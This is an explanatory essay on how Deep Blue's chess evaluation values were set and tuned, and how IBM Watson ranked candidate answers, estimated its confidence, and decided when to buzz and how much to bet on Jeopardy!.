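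This recollection comes from someone with a stake in the machine's reputation, but it fits what Kasparov's side found at the time. Friedel said that the 1997 version of Fritz matched 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute, and most of the others after six or eight hours. It never matched a handful of them, even with hints. He concluded that the difference was due to Deep Blue's programming rather than its speed.

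If Benjamin remembers correctly, the team chose the value of a lever for the moves that number would produce, not as their best estimate of what a lever was worth.

### Setting the values by hand

After the 1996 match, the project's manager, C. J. Tan, thought Deep Blue was already fast enough. Discover's *Deeper Blue?* quotes him as saying that it lacked "chess-specific knowledge and strategy". Benjamin joined the team full-time in August 1996, and the article reports that he was playing Deep Blue almost every day. He filled notebooks with the faults he found, and Joe Hoane, one of the engineers, turned his notes into code.

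The hard part was often saying what had gone wrong. Murray Campbell told Scientific American that the grandmasters tried to pinpoint a weakness, and then the whole team worked together to put it into words. A grandmaster can see that an exchange is premature without being able to state a rule for it, but the team had to give the chip a rule. Hsu said some of the rules were not in any chess book because they corrected strange behaviour that no human player would show.

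The team also tried to avoid this work by adapting Flash, a program for detecting similarities in genetic patterns. They hoped Deep Blue could recognise a position that resembled one from a grandmaster's game and apply the same reasoning. The attempt failed because chess is "just too chaotic," as Hoane told the *New York Times*. Moving one piece by one square can change everything about a position.

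There were too many numbers, 8,150 in all, for the engineers to choose one at a time. A program called the *evaluation function generator* filled in the registers and tables, using relationships the engineers had defined between groups of values. For example, a rule might make a rook on a central file worth a fixed proportion more than one at the edge, so that changing one number would change dozens of entries. Campbell and colleagues do not say how many independent choices determined the 8,150 parameters, but there may have been far fewer choices than parameters. Deep Thought's hardware had nearly 40,000 programmable values, and the software calculated all of them from about 100.

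### A scoring rule that changed during the game

The generator also adjusted the values before each search to suit the position on the board. A feature could therefore have one value when Deep Blue chose its 20th move and another when it chose its 21st.

The generator took too long to run during the search, so the static values reflected the position from which the search had started. They stayed the same even when the search reached a very different kind of position, such as an endgame after an exchange of queens, while the dynamic values adapted. The engineers thought that running the generator again after such changes would have helped greatly, but they found it too complicated to update only part of the chip's data.

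Suppose, with invented numbers, that Deep Blue is considering an exchange of queens. While the queens are still on the board, one static feature of the resulting position is worth 30 points, and the position scores 40 in total. Deep Blue makes the exchange because every alternative scores less than 40. Before the next search, the generator lowers the feature's value to 10, so the same position now scores 20. If one of the alternatives scored 35, Deep Blue gave it up for a position that it now scores lower.

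Deep Blue compared all the moves in a single search using one set of static values, so in that sense the comparison was fair. But the machine that played Kasparov used a new evaluation function for each search, so it had no fixed ranking of chess positions for the whole game. IBM also made a small demonstration version with a fixed evaluation function.

### The value of a draw

Chess programmers use the word *contempt* for an adjustment to the value of a draw. Against an opponent the program is likely to beat, they can lower that value so that the program avoids draws. Deep Blue's adjustments for the opponent and the match came from a contempt table with 256 entries, and they also varied with the pieces left on the board.

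Suppose Deep Blue can either force a draw or play on from a position that it scores at −20. If a draw is worth 0, it takes the draw. If the table lowers the value of a draw to −30, it plays on. If the table raises the value to 30, it takes the draw even when the alternative is a position that it scores at +20.

The right setting depends on facts outside the game, such as the match score. A player who leads by a point before the last game needs only a draw, while one who trails by a point has to win. The score isn't shown on the board, so it could not be found by searching ahead. The contempt table was one of the few places where the aim of winning the match, rather than reaching a good position, affected how Deep Blue ranked its moves.

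### Tools that checked the hand-set values

The engineers used automatic tools on two parts of the evaluation function. They used the first tool to look for "noisy" features in the 1996 machine, meaning those whose exact value seemed to make little difference. The tool adjusted the values of selected features step by step and kept the changes that helped, a method known as *hill-climbing*. If a value did not settle, the engineers examined that feature themselves.

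The engineers suspected that a noisy feature needed more context. A rook on an open file may be strong or useless depending on what guards the far end, so a single value for all such rooks is too high in some positions and too low in others. The tool's main result was a list of features for people to redesign. It picked out rooks on files, the mobility of pieces and king safety, and the engineers substantially changed all three for the 1997 chips. Campbell and colleagues do not say what measure of success the tool used.

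The second tool adjusted the values themselves. It used a method that Gerald Tesauro had developed for backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. Tesauro, an IBM researcher who later worked on Watson's game strategy, wanted a program to learn from the moves experts chose. Recording those choices is much easier than asking experts to score every possible move, which would take far too long and is not how they naturally think.

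Comparison training treats an expert's choice of move as a set of comparisons in which the expert prefers the resulting position to the position after any other move. Tesauro's neural network took two positions and learned to pick the better one. It had two identical halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number, and it compared the two numbers. This guaranteed that if the network ranked position A above B and B above C, it also ranked A above C.

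Tesauro trained the networks on 400 games of backgammon in which he had played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of positions, they chose his preferred move 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for networks trained on scores for individual moves. They needed only about 300 weights instead of 8,000, and they won 64 percent of their games against a commercial program, up from 59 percent.

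The IBM team applied this method to the *pawn shelter*, the pawns that protect a king. Suppose each sheltering pawn is worth 10 points, and an expert chooses a move that keeps two more of them in place over a move that gains 30 points for active pieces. On the current values, the expert has given up 30 points to keep 20. If the other values are right, each pawn must be worth more than 15. A single choice is weak evidence, but thousands of them can show that a value is too low.

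The numbers in this example are invented, but the team also found in the real training that the hand-set values for pawn shelter were consistently too low. They raised them before the 1997 match. Campbell and colleagues report only "some evidence" that this improved Deep Blue's play.

### Deep Thought and the 868 games

Deep Thought had relied more on automatic tuning. In the spring of 1988, Andreas Nowatzyk, a member of the Carnegie Mellon team, wrote a program that adjusted Deep Thought's roughly 100 underlying values to fit some 868 grandmaster games. In January 2000 he described the program from memory in notes that Jim, a TalkChess forum user, has reposted with a working copy.

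The program used *least squares*, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. If an oracle could give the correct score O(P) for every position P, the program could choose the values that made Deep Thought's own scores E(P) as close to it as possible, by minimising

error = Σ (O(P) − E(P))²

There was no such oracle, so the team used the moves of the player who had won each game, assuming they were better than the alternatives. Deep Thought searched each possible move to a depth of 3 ply and scored the result. The program then used these scores as its targets, but raised the target for the winner's move a little and lowered the others to compensate.

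For example, suppose the winner's move scores 20 and the three alternatives score 26, 10 and 4. The program might add 6 to the winner's move and subtract 2 from each alternative, giving targets of 26, 24, 8 and 2, with the winner's move now ranked first. The program looked for values that brought the scores closest to such targets across all the games, calculated new scores, and repeated the process. It ignored any move that changed the score by more than half a pawn, because a change that large probably came from a tactical sequence that the evaluation function could not be expected to capture.

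The first version made Deep Thought agree with the grandmasters more often but hardly improved the machine's play. Nowatzyk writes that agreeing with grandmasters and playing better "were not really the same thing". The team had Deep Thought play against itself and found that a later version, which made larger corrections for larger errors, produced somewhat stronger play. But it also pushed the scores of good and bad moves closer together, and the machine became more erratic. The team had to add another correction to keep the scores apart.

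The best values usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of tuning, but agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until round 20 or 30. In the later rounds, the program was presumably fitting peculiarities of the 868 games. Nowatzyk says there were too few games to tune so many values, and some features rarely occurred in them.

Thomas Anantharaman, another member of the Deep Thought team, later got better results from the same general idea. He tuned a software version of Deep Thought to agree with the moves in master-level games and tested each setting in 500-game matches against a fixed opponent (Anantharaman, 1997). Tuning the best existing values added 34 rating points, enough to score about 55 percent against a previously equal opponent. Tuning from scratch took about a week to reach 98 percent of the evaluation function's performance. So copying experts can produce a good evaluation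 function, provided somebody also checks whether it wins more games.

### What a score of 50 meant

Deep Thought's tuning program and Tesauro's method both learned from experts' choices, and neither fitted the scores to game results. Winning influenced the values through people's decisions. Deep Thought's program used game results to select whose moves to copy, its engineers used test games to choose which settings to keep, and Benjamin looked for faults with winning in mind. The values themselves reflected which features strong players seemed to prefer.

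A score of 50 therefore did not correspond to any particular chance of winning, although Hsu notes that an evaluation function may estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Some later programmers fitted their scores to game results, using a curve that converts an advantage in pawns into a percentage of wins. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* traces this approach to Michael Buro's 1995 work on the board game Othello.

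Deep Blue's values determined how much mobility the machine would give up for a safer king, or how many points of pawn structure it would give up for an open file. When the team raised the values for pawn shelter, Deep Blue required a larger gain elsewhere before it would weaken its king's defences.

Minimax never averages scores, so it only has to rank positions correctly. If the engineers had doubled every score, the basic search would have chosen the same moves. The main difference would have been that fixed amounts elsewhere in the machine, such as a 10-point bonus for a grandmaster's move or a 15-point drop that kept the search running, would have counted for half as much.

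## How did Watson find an answer and estimate its confidence?

Watson searched a stored library for possible answers to a clue, gathered evidence about each, and used trained models to turn that evidence into a confidence score, which estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Separate code then decided whether to buzz. Watson learned to weigh evidence by finding what the right answers to about 25,000 old clues tended to have in common, whereas Deep Blue's engineers set most of its values by hand.

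The main example in this section is a clue that Ferrucci and colleagues discuss: "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." The answer is Argentina. Bolivia is a tempting wrong answer because the news has often covered its border dispute with Chile.

### What the clue asks for

Watson first analysed the grammar of the clue to find its *focus*, the words that the answer can replace to turn the clue into a statement. In "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", the focus is "this country", which "Argentina" can replace. Watson also looked for the *lexical answer type*, the word in the clue that names the kind of thing the answer is, in this case "country".

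The engineers could not write special rules for every answer type. They found 2,500 different types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. About 12 percent of the clues gave no type. These clues called the answer only "it" or "this", or didn't refer to it at all.

Looking answers up in a database rarely worked either. A program could write the relation in the Chile clue as borders(Chile, x) and search a database for x, but this would return all three countries that border Chile, and the correct answer is the one with the longest border. Clues involved so many relations, phrased in so many ways, that Watson could answer fewer than 2 percent of them by lookup alone.

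Some clues contain more than one question. One called for the northernmost of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States. Watson could first run its whole system on the inner question to get Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and then find which of those is farthest north. Another clue described a single word as both an old term for an annoying child and a term for a rogue. Watson could answer each part separately and look for an answer that fitted both, which was "rapscallion". It could try several readings of a clue without first settling whether to split it, and the engineers expected the right reading to lead to the best-supported answer.

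### Finding candidate answers

Watson's library held encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauruses, news reports and literary works. Before the match, a program enlarged it by finding web pages related to these documents, cutting the pages into short passages and keeping the most informative ones. Watson also had databases of facts and word meanings.

To find candidate answers, Watson turned the clue into several queries and sent them to more than one standard search engine. Murdock and Tesauro explain in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that such an engine ranks a document higher if the query's words appear in it often, but gives less weight to words that are common throughout the library. "Chile" would therefore count for more than "country".

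When a search returned an encyclopedia article, Watson took the article's title as a candidate answer. When the search returned a passage, Watson picked out the names in it. For a few answer types, including "country" and "U.S. president", Watson could also take candidates from a fixed list.

*Explaining Watson Polymath Style*, a later analysis of the system, contrasts this use of titles with earlier question-answering programs, which first classified the question (who, when, how big) and then looked for passages with matching words or relations. It also describes Watson's late checking of answer types as an innovation. If a program discards every candidate of the wrong type at the start, one mistake about the type can remove the right answer. Watson kept candidates that seemed to be the wrong type and treated the poor match as one piece of evidence among many.

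Watson usually generated several hundred candidate answers for a clue, nearly all of them wrong. The engineers accepted the wrong ones because no later step could recover an answer the search had missed. They adjusted the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues, which left Watson little or no chance on the rest.

Running every test on every candidate would have taken too long, so Watson first used a few fast scorers to select candidates for further testing, a step the engineers called *soft filtering*. About 100 candidates passed. The others skipped the slower tests and went straight to the final ranking.

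### What the scorers measured

Watson then ran another search for each candidate that had passed and required the results to mention that candidate. For example, adding "Argentina" to the query can bring up a passage about Argentina's border with Chile that the first search ranked too low.

Scorers compared each candidate with this evidence. The full system had 50 scorers, according to *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013). The table describes five kinds.

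| Kind of scorer | What it measured | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the candidate is the kind of thing the clue asks for | Argentina is a country, while Buenos Aires is a city |
| Passage overlap | How closely a passage containing the candidate matches the clue | A sentence about Argentina that also mentions Chile and a land border |
| Time | Whether dates in the clue fit the candidate | Thoreau, born in 1817, cannot have taken a job in 1594, but Cervantes can |
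| Place | Whether locations, directions and borders fit | Beijing is in Asia and Sydney is not |
| Popularity | How well known the candidate is | Bolivia did well on this in the Chile clue |

Sixteen of the 50 scorers dealt with types. Different researchers had built them around different classifications of the world, and the team left each scorer's classification in place. Watson could also use PRISMATIC, a large collection of facts that a program had extracted from text. If a sentence described Aachen as a German city, the program recorded that Aachen was a city. Murdock and Tesauro report that, over many sentences, the program recorded Aachen often as a city or a town and less often as a junction.

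Watson could run several scorers on the same passage and get different results. For example, the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" could be compared with the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". One scorer counted the words that the clue and the sentence shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another measured the longest stretch of similar text, such as the date. These two scorers gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score because both names are in the sentence. A third compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the sentence, and scored Nixon higher because he was the one pardoned.

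The scores had no common scale because some were probabilities, some were counts, and some were categories. A single clue could produce hundreds of thousands of them, according to slides by IBM Research (2010). To process them in a few seconds, Watson divided the data for a clue into thousands of small packages, each containing only what one step needed, so that many processors could work at once (Epstein, Schor and colleagues, *Making Watson fast*, 2012).

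For the Chile clue, simple search scores and popularity favoured Bolivia, but Argentina scored higher on location, matching passages and source reliability. Watson still needed a way to weight each kind of evidence.

### From many scores to one confidence

Watson used *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability that something belongs to a class, here the class of correct answers. The formula is

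confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is one of the candidate's scores, and each β is that score's weight. β₀ is a constant, and e is about 2.718. The sum s has the same form as Deep Blue's evaluation function, but the first part of the formula converts it into a number between 0 and 1. If s is 0, the confidence is 0.5. Larger sums bring the confidence closer to 1, and smaller ones closer to 0.

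Suppose there are only three scorers, with a weight of 2 for type, 4 for place and 1 for popularity, and a constant of −4. These weights and the scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Type | Place | Popularity | Sum s | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −4 + 2 + 3.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Bolivia | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −4 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = −0.3 | 0.43 |

Watson picks Argentina. If place had a weight of 1 and popularity a weight of 4, Argentina's confidence would be 0.62 and Bolivia's 0.86, so Watson would wrongly pick Bolivia from the same evidence.

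The weights came from training. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) reports that the team ran Watson on about 25,000 *Jeopardy!* clues. This produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, an average of 228 per clue, each described by 550 numbers. An answer key prepared by people showed whether the answer in each pair was correct. The training program then looked for the weights that best separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

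The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently worked better. It had few settings to adjust, which mattered because the engineers had to retrain the models every time they changed a component.

The confidences of 0.88 and 0.43 in the example add up to more than 1, although the clue has only one right answer. A person who believed both numbers would be inconsistent. This can happen because the formula is applied to each pair of clue and answer separately and does not make the confidences for one clue add up to 1.

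Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1 in the main stages of training. The team counted each wrong answer as half an example because that gave the best results. In a simple model, this roughly doubles the odds the formula gives any answer, so a true probability of 0.5 would come out as about 0.67. Gondek and colleagues claim only that the output "may be used like a probability".

### Seven phases of ranking

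The finished system applied such models in seven phases. A candidate's confidence from one phase could become one of its scores in a later phase.

| Phase | What it did |
|---|---|
| 1. Hitlist normalisation | Made a first ranking and kept the best 100 answers |
| 2. Base | Ranked them again with separate models for different classes of question |
| 3. Transfer learning | Adjusted the result for rare classes of question |
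| 4. Answer merging | Combined answers that meant the same thing |
| 5. Elite | Ranked only the best five, with a model trained on the best five |
| 6. Evidence diffusion | Passed evidence between related answers |
| 7. Multi-answers | Joined answers when a clue asked for more than one |

The second phase needed separate models because a score can be informative for one kind of clue and useless for another. Puzzles, multiple-choice questions, questions asking for a date or a number, clues with no focus, and clues with no answer type each had their own weights. All other clues, presumably including the one about Chile, went to a default model. People chose these classes, and the program learned the weights for each.

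A rare class of clue might have too few past clues to train a model from scratch. One such class is the last clue of each game, which differs somewhat from the others in topic and difficulty. In the third phase, a model for these clues started with the general model's confidence and learned how much to adjust it.

Watson also needed to know how a candidate compared with its rivals. If 80 of 100 candidates are countries, being a country says little about which is right, but if only one is a country, that is strong evidence for it. For each score x, Watson therefore added a second version:

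standardised score = (x − average for this clue) / standard deviation for this clue

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose a type scorer gives 1 to a match and 0 to anything else. If one of five candidates matches, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so that candidate's standardised score is (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2. If four match, each gets (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5.

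Many scorers could not produce a score for a particular clue. A time scorer needs a date, for instance, and the Chile clue does not contain one. Watson filled such gaps with estimates instead of 0, which would have treated missing evidence as bad evidence. It could also add a flag marking the score as missing, and the training program gave this flag its own weight.

### Combining related answers

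"John F. Kennedy", "J.F.K." and "Kennedy" can all be the same answer. If Watson treated them as separate answers, the evidence would be split among them. For a clue asking for a president from Massachusetts, one passage might call John F. Kennedy a president and another might say that Jack Kennedy came from Massachusetts. Only an answer that combines the two names has both pieces of evidence.

Merging could also turn a right answer into a wrong one, for example if Watson wrongly merged "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and then gave the airport as its answer. To avoid this, Watson normally kept whichever form had ranked higher before the merger.

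In one practice game, Watson had to name what the Lady of the Lake gave to King Arthur. It merged "sword" and "Excalibur" and answered "sword", which had ranked higher. The host asked it to be more specific. Watson had recorded that "Excalibur" was a more specific form of the same answer, so it correctly answered "Excalibur".

When several passages supported an answer, Watson had to combine their scores too. For some scorers it kept only the best. For many passage scorers it used a *decaying sum*, which takes the passages from best to worst and halves the value of each further one:

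p₀ + p₁/2 + p₂/4 + p₃/8 + …

If one answer has two good passages, scoring 0.8 and 0.4, and another has six weak ones, scoring 0.3 each, the decaying sum ranks the first answer higher, by 1.0 to about 0.59, whereas a plain sum would rank the second higher, by 1.8 to 1.2.

The sixth phase dealt with answers that were related but different. One clue asked for the country a visitor can reach by flying into Sunan International Airport. Most texts say that the airport is in Pyongyang, so the passages favoured the city over the correct answer, North Korea. Watson could copy Pyongyang's scores to North Korea as additional evidence because Pyongyang is in North Korea and only North Korea was the right type of answer. Training determined how much the copied scores counted. The engineers admitted that this strategy was simple. It relied on a list of suitable relations they had prepared in advance, and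 it ignored what the relation meant in the particular clue.

### The game was missing from the scores

Watson's evidence scorers and training labels concerned only whether an answer was correct. No scorer represented the players' totals, the opponents or the chance of winning the game, so Watson would have ranked Argentina above Bolivia in the same way whether it was ahead by $20,000 or about to lose.

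The special model for the last clue of a game comes closest to being an exception. It existed because of a rule of the show, but it only adjusted for the kind of clue that appears in that position. Murdock and Tesauro describe the code for buzzing and betting as separate work that did not help Watson find correct answers.

### How accurate was Watson?

Confidence mattered because a player can decline to answer. The team therefore measured Watson's *precision*, the share of its answers that were right when it attempted only the clues it was most confident about. They used *accuracy* for the share that were right when it attempted every clue.

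Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary systems that each know the answers to 40 percent of clues. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so if it attempts half the clues, it gets 80 percent of those right and would earn money on the show. The second has meaningless estimates, so it gets 40 percent right no matter how many clues it attempts, and it would lose money.

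| System or player | Share of clues attempted | Share of those answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system, adapted to the quiz | 5% | 47% |
| The same system | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA at the end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA in 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| The full Watson system | 100% | 71.1% |
| Typical winners on the show | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings in his 2004 winning streak | 62% | 92% |

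The last two rows are not directly comparable with the rest, because human players could answer only when they beat their opponents to the buzzer, while Watson had no opponents in these tests. The figures still show that by 2010 Watson's answers were about as reliable as those of an ordinary winner. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote at the time that Watson had to improve to compete with the best players.

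The right answer was among Watson's candidates for about 85 percent of clues, and Watson ranked it first for about 71 percent. These figures come from different versions of the system, but together they suggest that when the right answer was among the candidates, Watson ranked it first about five times in six.

### What each component contributed

Brown and colleagues measured how much the evidence scorers contributed by removing them. Watson answered 71.1 percent of 3,508 new clues correctly with all 50 scorers, and 50.0 percent with none, using only the scores from the search stage. IBM's earlier system had answered 13 percent correctly on a different sample, so most of the improvement since then did not come from the evidence scorers.

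The 50 scorers together added 21.1 percentage points, an average of about 0.4 each. Removing any single scorer always lost less than a full point. The effect was usually too small to detect, since a test on a few thousand clues could reliably show only differences of about half a point or more. Brown and colleagues compare Watson to a suspension bridge that can lose any single cable.

A scorer could still be effective on its own. Removing all 16 type scorers lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points, and putting back only the best one recovered about 3, which leaves about 2 points for the other 15. These scorers overlapped so much that one could make up for the absence of another. When the team added components one at a time to a much simpler version of the system, many raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

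Other scorers made a large difference, but only on a few clues. One that used geographic knowledge added 1.9 points on the clues to which it applied, but much less across all clues.

Improving the final ranking also made Watson more accurate. Gondek and colleagues started from a single logistic regression and added their improvements in stages. Standardising the scores helped slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. Better handling of missing scores added 2.4 points, and the full set of phases added another 1.6. Together, the changes raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and precision by 5.9 points when Watson attempted 70 percent of clues.

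Watson's accuracy depended partly on its training for *Jeopardy!*. The team also tested it on questions from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search and question-answering systems, whose questions are much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2010 Watson answered 51 percent of them correctly without modification. After the team added some components made for TREC and retrained the ranking on TREC questions, it answered 67 percent correctly. Much of the system was the same, but evidence that pointed to a right answer in one set of questions was less reliable in the other.

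### How the team decided what to keep

The team wrote more than 500,000 lines of code, divided among over 130 component projects. Its members had backgrounds ranging from linguistics to machine learning. They chose among ideas that had little in common mainly by measuring how many clues the whole system got right.

*AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes how the researchers improved Watson. They ran the current system on a large set of clues and sorted its errors into classes. For each class, they estimated the *headroom*, which is how much the whole system would improve if they solved that problem completely. If the estimate was high enough, they developed and tested a new algorithm. They added the algorithm to the next version of the system if it helped. If it didn't, they reworked it, and they shelved it if it still had no effect.

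The headroom estimate could rule out an idea that looked promising. One clue said that the knight in *Ivanhoe* lost his inheritance "because of his love for her", and the answer was Rowena. Watson could not determine whether the clue was asking about "his" or "her". The researchers decided not to work on this problem, although it looked like a general problem of language, because they counted such clues and found extremely few.

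The team added new components to Watson through a test it called the *weekly run*. Researchers submitted their new components, and one person assembled the new version, retrained the models and ran the tests. As the system grew, the team ran the test every two or three weeks, and later only when enough had changed. Including smaller tests, the team ran over 7,000 experiments in about four years.

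The researchers never looked at the clues in the training and test sets. They got ideas from a third set, the development clues, which they could study freely. Without this separation, they might have designed components around particular test clues and mistaken the higher score for progress.

This common test unified the system. A scorer that compared dates and one that compared grammar shared no representation of a purpose, and neither measured how well the whole system was doing. With a few exceptions, the team accepted a component only if it raised the whole system's performance. But the test measured only what a component added at the time. Ferrucci and colleagues note that an algorithm's effect changed as the team added others that overlapped with it, so a component accepted in 2008 could make little difference by 2011.

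The team's measurements also reflected the game more closely than the training labels did. One was the *Coryat score*, which adds the dollar values of the clues a player gets right and subtracts the values of those the player gets wrong, ignoring all bets. A player who gets a $400 clue and a $1,000 clue right and a $600 clue wrong has a Coryat score of $800. The team calculated how often Watson's score on the clues from an old broadcast would have beaten the best human player's score in that broadcast. Brown and colleagues point out that even this measure ignored speed and strategy.

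## How did Watson decide when to buzz and how much to bet?

A separate strategy component decided when Watson buzzed and how much it bet. It estimated Watson's chance of winning from the current state of the game and, with some exceptions, chose the action that raised that chance most. The component that answered clues had no such estimate.

### The rules

*Jeopardy!* has two main rounds, each with a board of 30 clues in six categories. The player in control of the board picks a category and a dollar value, the host reads the clue, and the players may then buzz. If the first player to buzz answers incorrectly, the others may try, which is called a *rebound*. Whoever answers correctly picks the next clue.

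One clue in the first round and two in the second are *Daily Doubles*. They look like any other clue until a player picks one. Only that player may answer, after betting between $5 and their whole score (or the round's fixed limit, if that is higher).

The last clue is *Final Jeopardy*. The players see its category and make secret bets before they see the clue. A player with more than twice the score of either opponent at this point can guarantee a win by betting a small enough amount, because the others can at most double their money. This is called a *lockout*.

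Watson's strategy component decided which clue to pick, whether to buzz, and how much to bet on Daily Doubles and in Final Jeopardy, but it did not choose Watson's answers.

### A simulated quiz show

To estimate the chance of winning, the team needed far more games than people could play, so they built a simulator. For each simulated clue, the program drew random numbers to decide which players tried to buzz and whether they were right, without using any real clues. Tesauro and colleagues based the human players' rates of buzzing and answering correctly on about 3,000 past episodes, and modelled three levels of opponent.

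| | Average contestant | Champion | Grand champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to buzz on an ordinary clue | 61% | 80% | 85.5% |
| Right when answering one | 87% | 89% | 91.5% |
| Right on a Daily Double | 64% | 75% | 80.5% |
| Right in Final Jeopardy | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Watson's chance of beating two such players to the buzzer | 80% | 73% | 70% |

The team used the grand champion model, based on the ten best players in the records, to represent Jennings and Rutter. The models also simulated how people bet and pick clues. Average contestants like round bets of $1,000 or $2,000, but the team correctly guessed that champions would bet very aggressively against Watson.

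Before Watson played its 55 practice games against champions, the simulator, which used no actual questions, predicted that Watson would win 72.4 percent of them. Watson won 70.9 percent. Some predictions were further off. The simulator predicted that Watson would lead going into Final Jeopardy in 81 percent of the games, but Watson led in 89 percent.

The team then trained a neural network on millions of simulated games to estimate Watson's probability of winning from inputs that included the three players' scores and the number and value of the remaining clues. Deep Blue's scores, in hundredths of a pawn, did not correspond to any particular chance of winning. Watson's strategy component had winning as an explicit goal, because it calculated the chance of winning during the game and used it to make choices.

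### Betting on a Daily Double

The rule for a Daily Double was:

chance of winning with a bet = p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet)

Here p is the probability that Watson will answer correctly, and V is the network's estimate of Watson's chance of winning once its score has changed. Watson calculated this value for the possible bets and, before any adjustment for risk, ranked the bet with the highest value first.

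A player bets on a Daily Double before seeing the clue, so Watson estimated its chance of answering correctly from its results on earlier clues in the category, rather than from its confidence in a particular answer. The estimate came from a model of how well Watson did on Daily Doubles after getting a given number of those clues right and wrong. The highest estimate was 75 percent, when Watson had answered all four earlier clues correctly.

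Tesauro and colleagues work through a bet from an old broadcast. A contestant with $10,400 found the last Daily Double when the opponents had $11,400 and $9,400 and eight clues remained. The contestant bet $1,000. Assuming a 70 percent chance of a right answer, simulations gave these results:

| Bet | Chance of winning if right | Chance if wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 39% | 31% | 0.7 × 39 + 0.3 × 31 = 36.6% |
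| $10,400 | 70% | 3% | 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 3 = 49.9% |

Betting everything would have raised the contestant's chances by 13 percentage points, even though a wrong answer would almost certainly have lost the game. On these figures, the big bet is better at any confidence above about 47 percent. Between 47 and 50 percent, the big bet loses money on average but wins more games than the small bet.

When Watson was well ahead, the formula could favour a smaller bet than the one that would maximise its expected score. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000, its opponents had $4,200 each, and its confidence was 75 percent. Each dollar bet would gain 50 cents on average, so betting all $11,000 would maximise its expected score, but the formula favoured about $9,300. At 45 percent confidence it favoured the $5 minimum, and at 85 percent it favoured betting everything.

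The network made its worst mistakes near the end of a game, when a few hundred dollars can decide whether the leader has a lockout. For the games against champions, the team replaced it at that stage with live simulations of the remaining clues. In one of those games, Watson led with $19,800 to $14,300 and $13,000, with four clues left after the Daily Double. A bet of around $3,000 looked good because it protected the lead. For larger bets, the chance of winning rose steeply from $6,400, where a lockout first became possible, and peaked at about $12,000.

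With this change, Watson's average Daily Double bet lowered its chance of winning by only about 0.25 percentage points compared with the best possible bet. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that human contestants lower theirs by 2.9 to 4.0 points on the last Daily Double of a game, mostly by betting too little. The contestants bet $2,870 on average, while the best bets in the simulations averaged $6,220.

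### Limits on risk

In the practice game where the formula favoured $9,300, Watson bet $6,700 because the team had added two restraints. One was a penalty that grew with the gap between Watson's chances of winning after a right answer and after a wrong one. The other capped how much a wrong answer could reduce its chance of winning, compared with making the minimum bet.

Without these restraints, the formula took on "a frightening amount of risk", and the engineers had reason to distrust it because the network, the simulator and the estimate of Watson's confidence could each be wrong. The smaller bet lowered Watson's estimated chance of winning from 76.6 to 76.4 percent, but left that chance more than 10 percentage points higher if Watson got the clue wrong. Over a whole game, the restraints lowered Watson's chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points.

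A system that perfectly maximised its chance of winning would not give up even 0.2 points for a less alarming bet, but Watson was maximising an estimate of that chance. In some endgames the network's bets were systematically too large, so the cap improved Watson's real chances as well as reducing the risk.

For the televised match, the team also changed what Watson maximised. In practice games, it had maximised its probability of finishing first. The televised match was played over two games, with prizes of $1 million, $300,000 and $200,000, and the engineers argued at length over how much second place was worth. They settled on full credit for first place, half for second and none for third, because finishing second would still mean beating either Jennings or Rutter.

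Tesauro (2011) wrote in *Watson's wagering strategies* that Watson would take the prizes into account, but half credit for second place was much more than the money alone would justify. If first prize counts as 1 and third prize as 0, second prize is only 0.125.

The amount of credit given for second place could change Watson's bet. For example, a bold bet might give Watson a 60 percent chance of first place and a 40 percent chance of third, while a cautious one might give it a 55 percent chance of first, 20 percent of second and 25 percent of third. If second place counts as half a win, the cautious bet scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. If it counts as only 0.125 of a win, the bold bet scores higher, 0.60 to 0.575.

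### Hunting for Daily Doubles

Most contestants start at the top of a category and work down. Daily Doubles are usually in the lower three rows and almost never in the top one, so Watson jumped around the board looking for them. It first estimated each square's chance of holding a Daily Double from how often that square had held one in past episodes, then updated the estimates as players uncovered clues.

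The first round has only one Daily Double, which makes the calculation simple. Suppose one square has a 20 percent chance of holding it and another has an 8 percent chance. If the first square turns out to hold an ordinary clue, the second square's chance rises to 0.08 / (1 − 0.20) = 10 percent.

As long as a Daily Double remained, Watson picked the square with the highest value of

probability of a Daily Double + 0.1 × probability of keeping control of the board

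The engineers chose the weight of 0.1 because Watson won the most simulated games with it. They also tried picking the clue with the highest expected gain in score, which did not seem to help. Once the Daily Doubles were gone, Watson picked low-value clues in the category where it had the most to learn. The correct answers helped it work out what the category was about, and its accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points between the first and last clues.

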